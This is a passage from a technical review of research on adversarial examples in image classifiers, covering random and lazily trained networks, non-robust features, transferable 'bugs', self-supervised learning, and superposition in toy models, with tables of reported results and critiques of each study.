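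So training can make a network more fragile than its random starting point. De Palma and colleagues suggest that the CIFAR-10 networks may have relied on noise-like signals, because their test accuracy was 16.3 points below their training accuracy. That would fit either non-robust features or memorisation. They also suggest that MNIST digits are easier to place far from a decision boundary because they have plain backgrounds and similar sizes. The comparison covers only one design and two tasks, and similar distances to the boundary before and after training don't imply a similar cause.

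In the trained networks, the share of random images with an adversarial example grew in proportion to the L₁ distance over most of its range. For real images, the proportionality broke down at the smallest distances, because the networks were confident about most of those images and few lay near a boundary. The exponent depends on these small distances, so a random network may follow the power law more closely than a trained one.

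### Networks that barely move from their random start

A very wide network can learn a task while its weights hardly change, which theorists call lazy training. Such a network is nearly linear in its weights, meaning that its output is close to the initial output plus a weighted sum of the weight changes. The attack exploits a different property, linearity in the inputs, but a lazily trained network can retain that property from its random initialization.

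*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) defines the lazy regime for a ReLU network with one hidden layer of m units as training in which each unit's weight vector moves at most C₀/√m from its initial value. For an input of length 1, each unit's contribution then changes by at most C₀/√m. The output is the sum of the m contributions divided by √m, so it can change by up to C₀. This is enough to correct the untrained network's random outputs, which are about the same size. But the gradient with respect to the input has a length of about √d, where d is the input dimension, and when d is large these weight changes barely affect it. A single gradient step of length about 1/√d therefore still changes the network's answer.

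The theorem applies to every set of weights in the lazy regime at once, so no training method, including adversarial training, can avoid the problem without leaving the regime. But it requires m to be at least d^2.4 and at most a constant times exp(d^0.24). For MNIST's 784 inputs, the lower limit is about 9 million and the upper limit is about 141 times the constant, so unless the constant is huge, the theorem doesn't cover any network with that many inputs.

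The experiments are more convincing. Wang and colleagues trained networks to tell 0s from 1s on images resized to between 25 and 784 pixels. Every network had a test error below 1%, and the smallest successful perturbation shrank roughly as 1/√d, where d is the number of pixels. They then used adversarial training on networks with 1,000 hidden units, forcing the weights back into the lazy regime after every update. Accuracy under PGD attack fell to zero once the perturbation was slightly larger than 5/√d, which is 0.18 for a full-sized image scaled to length 1.

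Next, the researchers fixed the perturbation at 0.2 and raised the limit on how far the weights could move. Once that limit exceeded about 25/√m, adversarial training produced networks that resisted PGD completely. This is stronger evidence than the existence proofs, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the vulnerability changed with it. It supports the view that a network stays fragile when its weights stay near their random starting values. It also implies that a random start doesn't necessarily leave a network fragile if its weights move further, at least on a task this easy.

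### Adversarial noise that gives away the label

Another way to look for traces of the random initialization is to study the perturbations themselves. In *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022) made a one-step perturbation for each image in a dataset and gave it that image's label. They proved that a linear classifier can recover every label from the perturbations alone when the network has one hidden layer and is either random or trained in the lazy regime.

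The gradients of a random ReLU network point in similar directions for different inputs. Each gradient sums the same terms aₗwₗ, leaving out the units that are off for that input. For two unrelated inputs, about a quarter of the units are on for both, so the cosine of the angle between their gradients is about 0.5, compared with close to zero for unrelated directions. The attack moves against the shared direction for one label and along it for the other, so the sign of the perturbation along that direction reveals the label. This label information comes from the attacker, since the network has none. Bubeck and colleagues note that the same shared direction gives a random ReLU network a single perturbation that works for many inputs.

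When a ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with a very low learning rate, which keeps the weights near their initial values, the perturbations stayed perfectly separable throughout training. A linear classifier fitted to them also worked well on perturbations made for test images. With a learning rate a hundred times higher, the perturbations became less separable but were still easier to classify than the images.

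This suggests that networks trained in the usual way lose some of the random network's structure. Separability is an imperfect measure of that loss, because the size of each perturbation depends on the network's error on that image, and these errors become very uneven as training succeeds. Making the output probabilities more uniform before the attack restored some of the separability. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks also had more separable perturbations than ordinary ones, which suggests that separability measures more than closeness to the random start.

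### Input dimension in trained networks

In an untrained network, if the pixel scale is fixed, the L₂ norm of the smallest adversarial perturbation stays the same as the image grows. The mean squared change per pixel therefore falls exactly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the input dimension. Going from 64×64 to 400×400 pixels multiplies n by about 39, so the mean squared change per pixel should fall by the same factor.

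Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks that can be compared with this baseline. They used three sets of images at four resolutions, and measured the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives the factor by which this change fell between the lowest and highest resolutions for undefended networks. Food-30 contains photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB contains pictures made by ten image generators, and the task is to name the generator.

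| Network | Food-30 | ResynthDB |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 28 | 92 |
| ResNet-50 | 8 | 132 |
| EfficientNet | 14 | 8 |
| CLIP encoder with a small classifier | 7 | 26 |
| Random-network prediction | 39 | 39 |

The factors range from 7 to 132. ResNet-50 is well below the prediction on one dataset and well above it on the other, so something besides the number of inputs must have a large effect. The task is an obvious candidate, since telling image generators apart probably depends on faint, fine-grained traces.

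The encoder in the CLIP row resizes every image to 224×224 pixels, so its input dimension never changed, and its weights were frozen. The perturbation needed on Food-30 still fell sevenfold, so a larger input layer can't explain the fall. The extra detail in the sharper photographs may have caused it, or the attacker may have benefited from having more pixels to change before the resizing.

The theorems on random networks hold for any fixed input, so they don't need the assumption about image classes that weakens most other proofs based on high dimension. But they do assume that the weights are random, which stops being true once training moves them far enough.

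### Why random weights do not explain attacks on trained networks

A statement that is true of most random weights can be false for trained weights. In Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white problem, a linear classifier with random weights would usually change its answer after an L₂ perturbation of less than 1. The linear SVM they trained on the same images had the same architecture and number of inputs but needed a perturbation of about 35, so training removed nearly all of the fragility.

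Adversarially trained networks show the same thing to a lesser degree, since they can share their architecture, input size and starting weights with ordinary networks. Wang and colleagues state that the proofs for random networks do not explain why networks trained by gradient descent have adversarial examples. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay close enough to linear for their argument to apply.

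De Palma and colleagues suggest one way that results about untrained networks might extend to trained ones. If the correct labels came from a random network, and a learner used Bayesian inference starting from the same distribution of random networks, its classifiers would have exactly the same adversarial distances as untrained networks, averaged over the possible labels. They conjecture that something similar holds more broadly if the training labels look typical of a random network. Labels for photographs are unlikely to meet this condition, because changing a typical CIFAR-10-sized image by about 2% can be enough to change a random network's answer, while a person would give a photograph the same label after much larger changes.

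Researchers could test for a connection by saving a network's weights before training and comparing its gradients for the same images before and after. Gradients that still point in similar directions would mean the attack exploits something that was there from the start, while nearly perpendicular ones would mean it exploits something the network learned. Running the comparison at several learning rates would show whether the connection fades as the weights move further from their initial values. Researchers could also make adversarial examples for the untrained network and count how often these fool the trained one, compared with random noise of the same size.

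## Networks retrained on perturbed images or with other objectives

Experiments with random-label and untrained networks show that a model can be vulnerable without non-robust features (fragile patterns that predict the label), but not whether ordinary networks rely on these features. To test this, researchers retrain networks on images in which the fragile patterns indicate one class and everything a person can see indicates another. If the retrained network then classifies ordinary photographs correctly, it has probably learned the classes from the fragile patterns.

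### Random and shifted targets

Ilyas and colleagues built their training sets from CIFAR-10 and an ordinary ResNet-50:

1. Choose a target class for each training image.
2. Run 100 steps of PGD to make the network assign the image to that class, with an L₂ perturbation of at most 0.5.
3. Label the perturbed image with the target class.
4. Train a new network on these images and labels, and test it on unaltered test images with their true labels.

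The result looks to a person like mislabelled photographs. In the random-target version, a picture of a dog can get any label. In the shifted-target version, each image gets the label of the next class in the list, so every dog is labelled "frog" and every frog "horse". The new networks had a test accuracy of 63.3% with random targets and 43.7% with shifted ones, compared with 10% for guessing. On ImageNet photographs grouped into nine classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

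Each way of choosing targets makes up for a weakness in the other. With random targets, robust features start out unrelated to the label, but the attack can create a weak correlation. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2019) gives the example of a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attack can change by 0.1. Among images with the random target "cat", half are cats with a value of 1.1 and half are dogs with a value of −0.9. The average is 0.1 instead of zero, which may be enough for the new network to learn what a real cat looks like. With shifted targets, every image labelled "cat" is a dog with a value of −0.9, so a network that learned from this feature would call dogs cats and do badly on the true labels.

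Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect by fitting linear classifiers that could use only ten robust features. Test accuracy was 23.5% with random targets and 6.81% with shifted ones. Robust features can therefore explain part of the 63.3%, and perhaps a larger part than Goh's linear features reveal, but they can't explain the 43.7%. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which appears to be the ImageNet figure.)

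Shifted targets bias the result in the opposite direction. The class a person sees in the image perfectly predicts the training label, so the network can learn to use that instead of the fragile patterns. The 43.7% figure therefore probably understates how well those patterns predict the class.

Ilyas and colleagues also built both training sets with an adversarially trained network, whose answers small perturbations rarely change. Test accuracy fell to 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with shifted ones. They then scored the shifted-target networks against shifted test labels, counting "frog" as the right answer for a dog:

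| Network that the attack targeted | Retrained network, true labels | Retrained network, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 5.8% | 65.5% |

Without useful perturbations, the retrained network learned to give each visible class the wrong label. When the perturbations were useful, it relied more on non-robust features, even though the visible content predicted every training label. This is the best evidence that ordinary training uses non-robust features.

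Training on shifted targets also closes a loophole in the definition of useful, non-robust features. The sum of a robust feature and a useless fragile pattern formally counts as one. Engstrom and colleagues point out that an attack would flip only the useless part of such a sum, so a network trained this way would learn the wrong classes. The fragile patterns must therefore predict the class on their own.

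Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-target experiment on five medical image datasets. Accuracy was well above chance on all five, including 59.24% on a set of tissue images where guessing would give 11%. They didn't try shifted targets, so leaked robust features may account for some of this accuracy. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that fragile patterns mislead ordinary networks even on some unmodified test images, and that robust networks classify these images better.

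### Robust and non-robust versions of a dataset

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the data. For each training image x, they started from another training image chosen at random and adjusted its pixels to solve

min over x_r of ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂

where g(x) is the list of activations in a network's last hidden layer. The new image x_r keeps the label of x. If g comes from an adversarially trained network, this gives a robust dataset, whose images look like x. If g comes from an ordinary network, it gives a non-robust dataset, whose images still look mostly like the random starting image.

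| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at L₂ ε = 0.25 | Accuracy at L₂ ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, non-robust dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robust dataset gave a fairly robust network at ε = 0.25. The architecture and training method stayed the same while the data changed, so they can't fully explain vulnerability. But the network was much less robust than the adversarially trained one. Part of the gap comes from training on robust images and testing on ordinary ones. At ε = 0.25, the network's accuracy was 77.33% on its own training images and 62.49% on a robust version of the test set, compared with about 48% on the ordinary test set.

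Networks trained on a robust dataset keep little of their robustness under larger perturbations. Crawford and colleagues found that one such network had 2.0% accuracy at an L∞ ε of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured 12.37% accuracy at 4/255 using AutoAttack. They conclude that the robustness Ilyas and colleagues reported gave a false sense of security.

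This criticism seems too strong. At an L₂ ε of 0.5, Li and colleagues measured 18.93%, close to the original 21.85%. The later tests used L∞ limits of 4/255 and 8/255, which allow much larger perturbations, with L₂ lengths of up to 0.87 and 1.74. Changing the training data does protect a network, but only against very small perturbations.

Li and colleagues also found that accuracy under the L₂ attack was 8.24% without data augmentation and 19.49% with random flips and crops. Anyone comparing a robust dataset with an ordinary one should therefore use the same augmentation for both.

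### Learning from a network's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unperturbed. He trained a ResNet-18 for two passes through CIFAR-10, relabelled the training images with its predictions, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these alone had 49.7% accuracy on the true test labels. In another experiment, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothing, and a new network trained on those pictures and labels recognised 91.04% of handwritten digits.

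Wallace concludes that retraining on adversarial examples is an indirect form of distillation, in which the labels pass on what the original network has learned. Engstrom and colleagues mostly accept this description but say that the labels pass on features. If the original network is undertrained and labels a horse on grass as a frog, the new network can learn to associate green backgrounds with frogs, which helps it classify real photographs. The original network must have learned something predictive for the new one to do well.

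*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) proposes a geometric explanation in which natural images lie on a thin surface in the input space, and training places the decision boundary a short distance off that surface, on different sides for different classes. The adversarial examples then form a second surface nearby. A network trained on them with their target labels could place its boundary so that the original images fall on the correct side. The paper presents this explanation as simpler than the one based on features, but not necessarily in conflict with it.

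If either distillation or geometry were enough, retraining should work with any perturbation that crosses the original network's boundary. But it doesn't.

### Attacks that spare other networks

Nakkiran designed an attack to fool one network and leave others unaffected. It minimises

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where f is the network under attack, t the target class and y the true class. The fᵢ are ten more networks with the same design, trained from different random weights. Lowering L(f, x, t) moves f towards the target, while lowering the average keeps the other ten on the true class. Nakkiran then tested transfer on a newly trained network that had played no part in the attack, and repeated the shifted-target experiment.

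| Attack | Success on f | Transfer to a new network | Retrained network, true labels | Retrained network, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ ε = 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, same ε | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L₂ ε = 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, same ε | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The networks trained on Nakkiran's examples learned the visible classes under shifted labels, and almost nothing that links images to their true labels. So almost every image has an adversarial example within 8/255 that works on one network but rarely on another, and a new network trained on such examples learns almost nothing about the target class. Nakkiran calls these examples bugs, and concludes that whether an attack finds features or bugs depends on its search method.

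The shifted targets make this result look slightly stronger than it is. Keeping ten networks on the true class may strengthen the fragile patterns of that class, and the new network then learns to associate them with the wrong label. Random targets avoid this problem, because the true class no longer predicts the label. Crawford and colleagues tried both:

| Attack | Random targets | Shifted targets |
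|---|---|---|
| PGD | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Nakkiran's non-transferring attack | 11.3% | 7.8% |

With random targets and the non-transferring attack, accuracy on the true labels was barely above chance, which supports Nakkiran's interpretation.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed non-robust features were the only cause of adversarial examples. They claim that some adversarial examples come from such features, so removing every bug would not make networks robust. They also say they never claimed the dataset was the only cause, since some architectures might be unable to learn its non-robust features. They see Nakkiran's experiment as further support for their account of transfer. Ilyas and colleagues had trained five architectures on shifted-target data and found that the ones that learned more from it were easier to fool with transferred attacks. Nakkiran's examples fit this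 trend because they do not transfer to other networks, and networks trained on them learn nothing useful.

This is a reasonable defence, but it means that the account explains only some of a network's adversarial examples, so it isn't universal.

They also say in their reply that networks trained on shifted targets rely more on non-robust features than on robust ones. That was true in their experiment and in Nakkiran's with L₂ perturbations. With his L∞ perturbations, the network trained on ordinary PGD examples matched the shifted labels more often (40.4%) than the true ones (23.7%). So which features a network relies on more depends on the attack or other details of the setup.

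### Measuring how many attacks use shared features

Crawford and colleagues tried to find out how often an ordinary attack produces each kind of example. For each network they attacked, they averaged the outputs of four others, trained from different random seeds, into a single prediction F. Their score for an original image x and its adversarial version x′ is

score = JS(F(x), F(x′)) / average JS between clean images of the two classes

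JS is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The two classes are the original class and the class the attack produced. A score of 1 means that the four networks' probabilities differ as much between x and x′ as between two ordinary images of those classes, while a score near zero indicates a bug.

The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under 100-step PGD. The last column covers only successful attacks.

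| Training | ε (L∞) | Accuracy under attack | Attacks scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| Sharpness-aware | 1/255 | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| Sharpness-aware | 3/255 | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| Sharpness-aware | 8/255 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
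| Ordinary, robust dataset | 3/255 | 42.2% | 40.3% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 8/255 | 2.0% | 9.6% |

For the ordinary network, most successful attacks at ε = 1/255 were bugs, but almost none were at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues infer that bugs need smaller perturbations than features do, and that gradient attacks favour features once ε is large enough.

Nakkiran's attack found a bug for nearly every image at 8/255, so bugs still exist at that size. PGD keeps lowering the loss for the target class after the network's prediction has changed, so with a larger perturbation limit it may move past a bug to patterns that other networks share. A better way to count bugs would be to score each image at its smallest successful perturbation.

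The 36.6% for the adversarially trained network is a share of successful attacks, so it doesn't mean that this network has more bugs than the ordinary one. Given its clean accuracy of 87.8%, the attack at 8/255 overturned its predictions on about 26% of all images, and bugs made up roughly 10% of all images. Crawford and colleagues conclude that adversarial training protects against both kinds of attack. The share varies a lot between datasets. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, only 9.4% of successful attacks on the robust network at 8/255 scored below 0.10.

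### Sharpness-aware training and robust datasets

Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network so that its loss stays low when its weights change slightly. Crawford and colleagues tried it because the loss had a sharp minimum around the bugs they examined but curved about as gently around feature-based examples as around natural images.

Sharpness-aware training made bugs much rarer. At 1/255, the share of attacks scoring below 0.10 fell from 64.3% to 27.8%, and accuracy under attack rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. To test whether the features had also become more robust, Crawford and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that fooled the network when the attack took its gradients from the other four. This perturbation averaged 0.013 in L∞ for both ordinary and sharpness-aware training, and 0.051 for adversarial training. Sharpness-aware training therefore seems to remove bugs but leave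 the features as fragile as before.

It is a useful control because it changes one supposed cause and apparently not the other. Removing many of the bugs helped at 1/255 but not at 8/255, where accuracy was below 1% either way. At the perturbation sizes researchers usually test, bugs are not the main reason ordinary CIFAR-10 networks fail.

The same score helps explain why robust datasets give so little protection. If those datasets removed the fragile features and left the bugs, most successful attacks on a network trained on one should be bugs, but at 8/255 only 9.6% of the successful attacks scored below 0.10. Crawford and colleagues then used this network to build a second robust dataset, and its images looked like those of a non-robust dataset. The network had apparently relearned fragile patterns from images that were supposed to contain only robust ones. Crawford and colleagues suggest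 that robust features are partly made up of non-robust ones, so a network trained in the ordinary way can still learn the fragile parts.

### Whether shared features come from the data

The score assumes that a perturbation has changed features of the data if it also changes the output of networks trained from other seeds. Crawford and colleagues support this with the retraining results and with a test of data augmentation. In the augmentation test, they altered adversarial examples with the random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in training. The network still gave the target class for 95.1% of PGD examples, but for 3.9% of non-transferring examples, and it returned to the true class for 85.7% of the non-transferring ones. Both tests separate the extremes well, but they don't show how to interpret intermediate scores such as 0.3 or 0.6.

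Besides predictive features, networks trained from different seeds share an architecture, a training method, and the same training images with the same labelling errors. If all five networks have memorised the same mislabelled picture, an attack that exploits it could transfer and get a high score, even though the memorised pattern predicts nothing about new images. Maennel and colleagues found that networks learn similar early filters even from random labels, and these filters could be another source of shared weaknesses.

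Stevinson and colleagues studied small networks that had to store more features than they had dimensions. The transfer of attacks between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks arranged their features more similarly. Correlations in the data influence that arrangement, so the data are partly responsible. But the attacks worked through interference between features, including features irrelevant to which of the two classes was correct. A weakness can therefore come from the data and be shared by many networks without being a useful feature in Ilyas and colleagues' sense.

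The assumption can also fail in the other direction, because one network may learn a predictive pattern that the other four missed, and an attack on that pattern would count as a bug. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not hold when performance varies a lot between training runs.

To test the score, a researcher could train five networks on the same fixed random labels and score attacks on their training images. These networks have no predictive features, so high scores would show that the method can mistake shared memorisation for data features. The researcher could also sort ordinary PGD examples by score, then train one new network on the high-scoring examples and another on an equal number of low-scoring ones. If the score measures predictive features, the network trained on the high-scoring group should do much better on unaltered images.

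### Contrastive learning, masked images and diffusion

Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are useful to networks that learn without labels. They used three methods:

- contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image
- masked image modelling, in which it fills in hidden patches
- diffusion, in which it removes added noise

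They trained a network with each method on the robust and non-robust versions of a dataset, then fitted a linear classifier to its internal activations using the labels of that same version. They divided the resulting test accuracy by the accuracy of the same method on the original images. Their overall measure is the lowest of these ratios across the three methods and ordinary supervised training. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the ratios for three of the four methods were:

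| Method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.775 | 0.074 |

Li and colleagues give 0.134 as the lowest non-robust ratio on Tiny ImageNet, but their own figure for contrastive learning is lower. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, not "real" features.

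The comparison is uneven, though. An image in the non-robust dataset looks like one class but is labeled as another, and only a faint pattern in it matches the label. A network trained without labels can fill in patches or remove noise using the visible content, so its training does little to preserve that pattern. The linear classifier then has to predict the label from activations that mostly reflect content from a different class. In the robust dataset, the visible content matches the label, so this problem doesn't arise. The low ratios show that these methods discard the fragile patterns, but the patterns may still predict the class.

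A second experiment avoids some of this difficulty. Li and colleagues generated non-robust images with a contrastive network, starting from random noise. Contrastive learning on these images gave 60.02% accuracy, but supervised training gave 18.71%, even though it could use the labels. Diffusion training on images made with a diffusion network gave 31.08%, while supervised training on the same images gave 14.07%. Different ways of learning therefore seem to depend on different fragile patterns.

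Adversarial examples showed the same divide, transferring well between three supervised architectures but poorly between supervised and contrastive networks with the same architecture. The divide isn't absolute, however, because attacks that don't target the classification loss can still reduce classification accuracy. In one test, accuracy was 78.51% without an attack, 70.31% under an attack on the full contrastive loss, and 33.20% under a simpler attack that only pushed the network's output away from its output for the original image. An attack on the classification loss reduced accuracy to 0.78%.

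These results limit the non-robust-features account but do not refute it. Ilyas and colleagues define a useful feature by its correlation with the label, and their retrained networks show that such features exist and that supervised training uses them. Li and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires a feature to be useful under every method of learning. Their results still count against the broader idea that the data contain one set of fragile features that any successful network will learn.

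The account also doesn't directly explain why networks trained without labels are vulnerable. Even after contrastive learning on a robust dataset, a network had only 0.23% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. One could extend the account by saying that each objective has its own non-robust features, which would fit the 60.02% result. To test this, a researcher could train a network without labels on ordinary photographs, freeze it, and fit a linear classifier to its activations for shifted-target images made with a supervised network. Because the frozen network would have learned from unaltered images, accuracy well above chance on the true labels would directly show that it responds to the same fragile patterns.

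## Toy models in which superposition is set by hand

Retraining experiments show that ordinary networks respond to fragile patterns that people ignore, but they don't explain why. One possible reason is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions and the features interfere with one another. Researchers have no way to turn superposition up or down in an ordinary network, so they test this explanation directly in toy models where they can control it.

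### The toy model

Gorton and Lewis used a simplified version of a model from Elhage and colleagues. The input x is a list of 100 numbers, each standing for one feature. The network compresses the list to 20 numbers, h, and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W has 20 rows and 100 columns, and column i is the direction in which the network stores feature i. A negative bias b lets the ReLU remove small spurious outputs. Training minimises the mean squared difference between x̂ and x.

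The researcher controls superposition through the sparsity S, the probability that a feature is zero in a given input. If all 100 features are always active, any overlap causes errors on every input, so the network performs best when it stores about 20 features and ignores the rest. If features are rarely active, two overlapping features are seldom active together, so storing more than 20 adds little error.

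The measure of superposition is the number of features per dimension, ‖W‖² / 20, where ‖W‖² is the sum of all the squared weights. The column for a stored feature has a length of about 1 and the column for an ignored feature has a length of about 0, so the sum roughly counts the stored features. (The published formula divides by the number of features, 100. That would keep the result at about 1 or below, so it is probably a slip for the number of hidden units.)

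### How interference adds up

Five features stored in two dimensions are enough to show the effect. Suppose their directions are evenly spaced, 72° apart. Each direction then has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. If feature 1 has the value 1 and the rest are zero, features 2 and 5 each receive a false signal of 0.31, which a bias of −0.31 cancels.

An attacker now wants the network to report feature 2, using a perturbation with an L₂ length of 0.1. Raising input 2 by 0.1 raises output 2 by 0.1. But the attacker can do better without touching input 2 at all, by raising inputs 1 and 3 by 0.025 each and lowering inputs 4 and 5 by 0.066 each (if inputs may go below zero). Output 2 then rises by

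2 × 0.025 × 0.31 + 2 × 0.066 × 0.81 = 0.12

A perturbation of length ε can shift a feature's output, before the ReLU, by up to ε times the length of that feature's row in WᵀW, the table of overlaps between features. If 100 features are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the row's length is √(100/20) ≈ 2.2, and the typical overlap between two features is 0.2. An attacker who leaves the target feature alone can still shift that feature's output by 2ε by changing each of the other 99 features by about 0.1ε.

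In one layer, fivefold superposition only roughly doubles the damage an attacker can do to a single feature. Gorton and Lewis argue that the damage compounds across layers, because each layer's corrupted output is the next layer's input. Ten layers that each multiplied the perturbation by 2.2 would together multiply it by about 3,000. Such compounding would require the damage from each layer to line up with the weak directions of the next, which a toy model with one hidden layer can't test.

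### Changing superposition, then changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 toy models, in which the share of active features ranged from 100% down to 10%. They attacked each one with an L₂ perturbation a tenth as long as the average input. The attack first added a little noise, because ReLU can hide the gradient at the starting point, and then took one gradient step. They compared each model's vulnerability with that of the model whose features were always active, which has no superposition.

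Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a sharp dip where the features formed antipodal pairs, in which two features point in opposite directions. If only one feature in a pair is active, the other's output is negative and ReLU sets it to zero. Each feature also overlaps with only one other, so an attacker has fewer side effects to combine. This may explain the dip, though Gorton and Lewis leave the question open. The dip may also depend on the attack, since an older attack that targets one output at a time gave a correlation of about 0.99 between superposition and vulnerability.

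Gorton and Lewis also tested whether making a model more robust reduces superposition. Adversarial training, with equal weight on clean and attacked inputs, lowered the number of features per dimension at a given sparsity. In the pair of models they examined closely, the average overlap between features was about twice as high in the ordinary model as in the robust one. But adversarially trained models were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that robustness depends on the arrangement of the features as well as their number.

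In the first experiment, changing sparsity also changes the data. Gorton and Lewis think this should work against their result, since sparser inputs leave fewer ReLU units open to an attack. Changing sparsity also changes how many features the network stores, which is a more serious problem. The comparison model ignores about 80 of its 100 inputs, so perturbing those does nothing. Networks that store more features could therefore be more vulnerable because more of their inputs affect the output, whether or not the features overlap. Testing this requires a network that stores many features without overlap.

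### Separating overlap from the number of features

Stevinson and colleagues built such a network. Their input has k blocks of numbers, one for each class, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. The network compresses the input to m numbers and computes a logit for each class from those:

h = W_e x

z = W_d h

The correct class is always known exactly, so an attack counted as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct class. When m equals k, the network can give every class its own direction. None of the 1,000 attempted attacks on such networks succeeded.

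They also varied k and m and measured accuracy under attack with ε = 0.2:

| Size of bottleneck | One class per dimension | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Accuracy with one class per dimension is below 100%, probably because some perturbations also changed the correct class. The results in the table contradict the critic's objection, at least for this task. The network with 10 classes in five dimensions kept 87.2% accuracy, while the one with only 8 classes in two dimensions kept 11.1%, so the number of features can't account for the difference.

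Stevinson and colleagues also derived the best L₂ perturbation for moving an input from class j to class c:

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_c − w_j)

where w_c is the row of W_d that computes the logit for class c. They compared this direction with the perturbations that PGD found. The average cosine similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction, while random directions scored zero. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds. The network is linear, so the formula is simply the gradient of the gap between the two logits, and PGD follows gradients. It would hold with or without superposition. The result for SPSA, which estimates gradients by comparing outputs, is slightly more informative, with similarities of 0.86 and 0.79 in the two larger settings.

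Their small example with three classes in two dimensions shows why the arrangement of features matters. Class 1 is at (1, 0) and class 2 is at (0, 1). If class 3 is at (1, 1)/√2, the best attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change the input for class 3. If class 3 is at (1, −1)/√2, the same attack strongly lowers that input. Both networks have 1.5 features per dimension, but a perturbation of a given length closes the gap between classes 1 and 2 about 40% faster in the second network.

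The same reasoning explains why attacks transferred more often between toy networks with similar arrangements. Rotating all the directions together leaves their overlaps unchanged, so two networks with the same arrangement have the same best attacks. Attacks transferred least often when inputs for different classes were independent, because networks trained from different seeds then arranged the classes differently. Linking the classes in pairs raised the transfer rate to 33%, and nearly every attack transferred when a correlation arranged all the classes in a ring.

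### Linear classifiers without superposition

The toy classifier has no nonlinearity, so it is a linear classifier with weights W_d W_e, and its bottleneck forces the classes to overlap. Ordinary linear classifiers of MNIST digits have no such bottleneck. With 784 inputs, a ten-class model has plenty of room for ten separate directions, and a two-class model needs only one, yet both models are vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

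Superposition is therefore not necessary for adversarial examples, which conflicts with a literal reading of the title of Gorton and Lewis's paper. Superposition could still be the main cause in deep networks, but Gorton and Lewis would need to show that whatever makes linear models vulnerable matters less there. Their controls didn't include a linear classifier.

### Image classifiers with a bottleneck

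Stevinson and colleagues tested their account on vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. They inserted a bottleneck of m dimensions just before the last layer. For each successful attack they measured how far it pushed each logit, left out the original and target classes, and correlated the rest with the pushes that the overlaps predicted. On CIFAR-10, with PGD at an L∞ ε of 2/255, the results were:

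| Bottleneck m | Average overlap between classes | Correlation with prediction | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlations show that overlap affects what an attack does to the other classes. Some of this effect is built in, because with two dimensions and ten classes, any change that lowers one logit and raises another largely determines how the remaining eight move. Replacing a picture of a truck with a real picture of a car might give a similar correlation, so that comparison would be a useful control.

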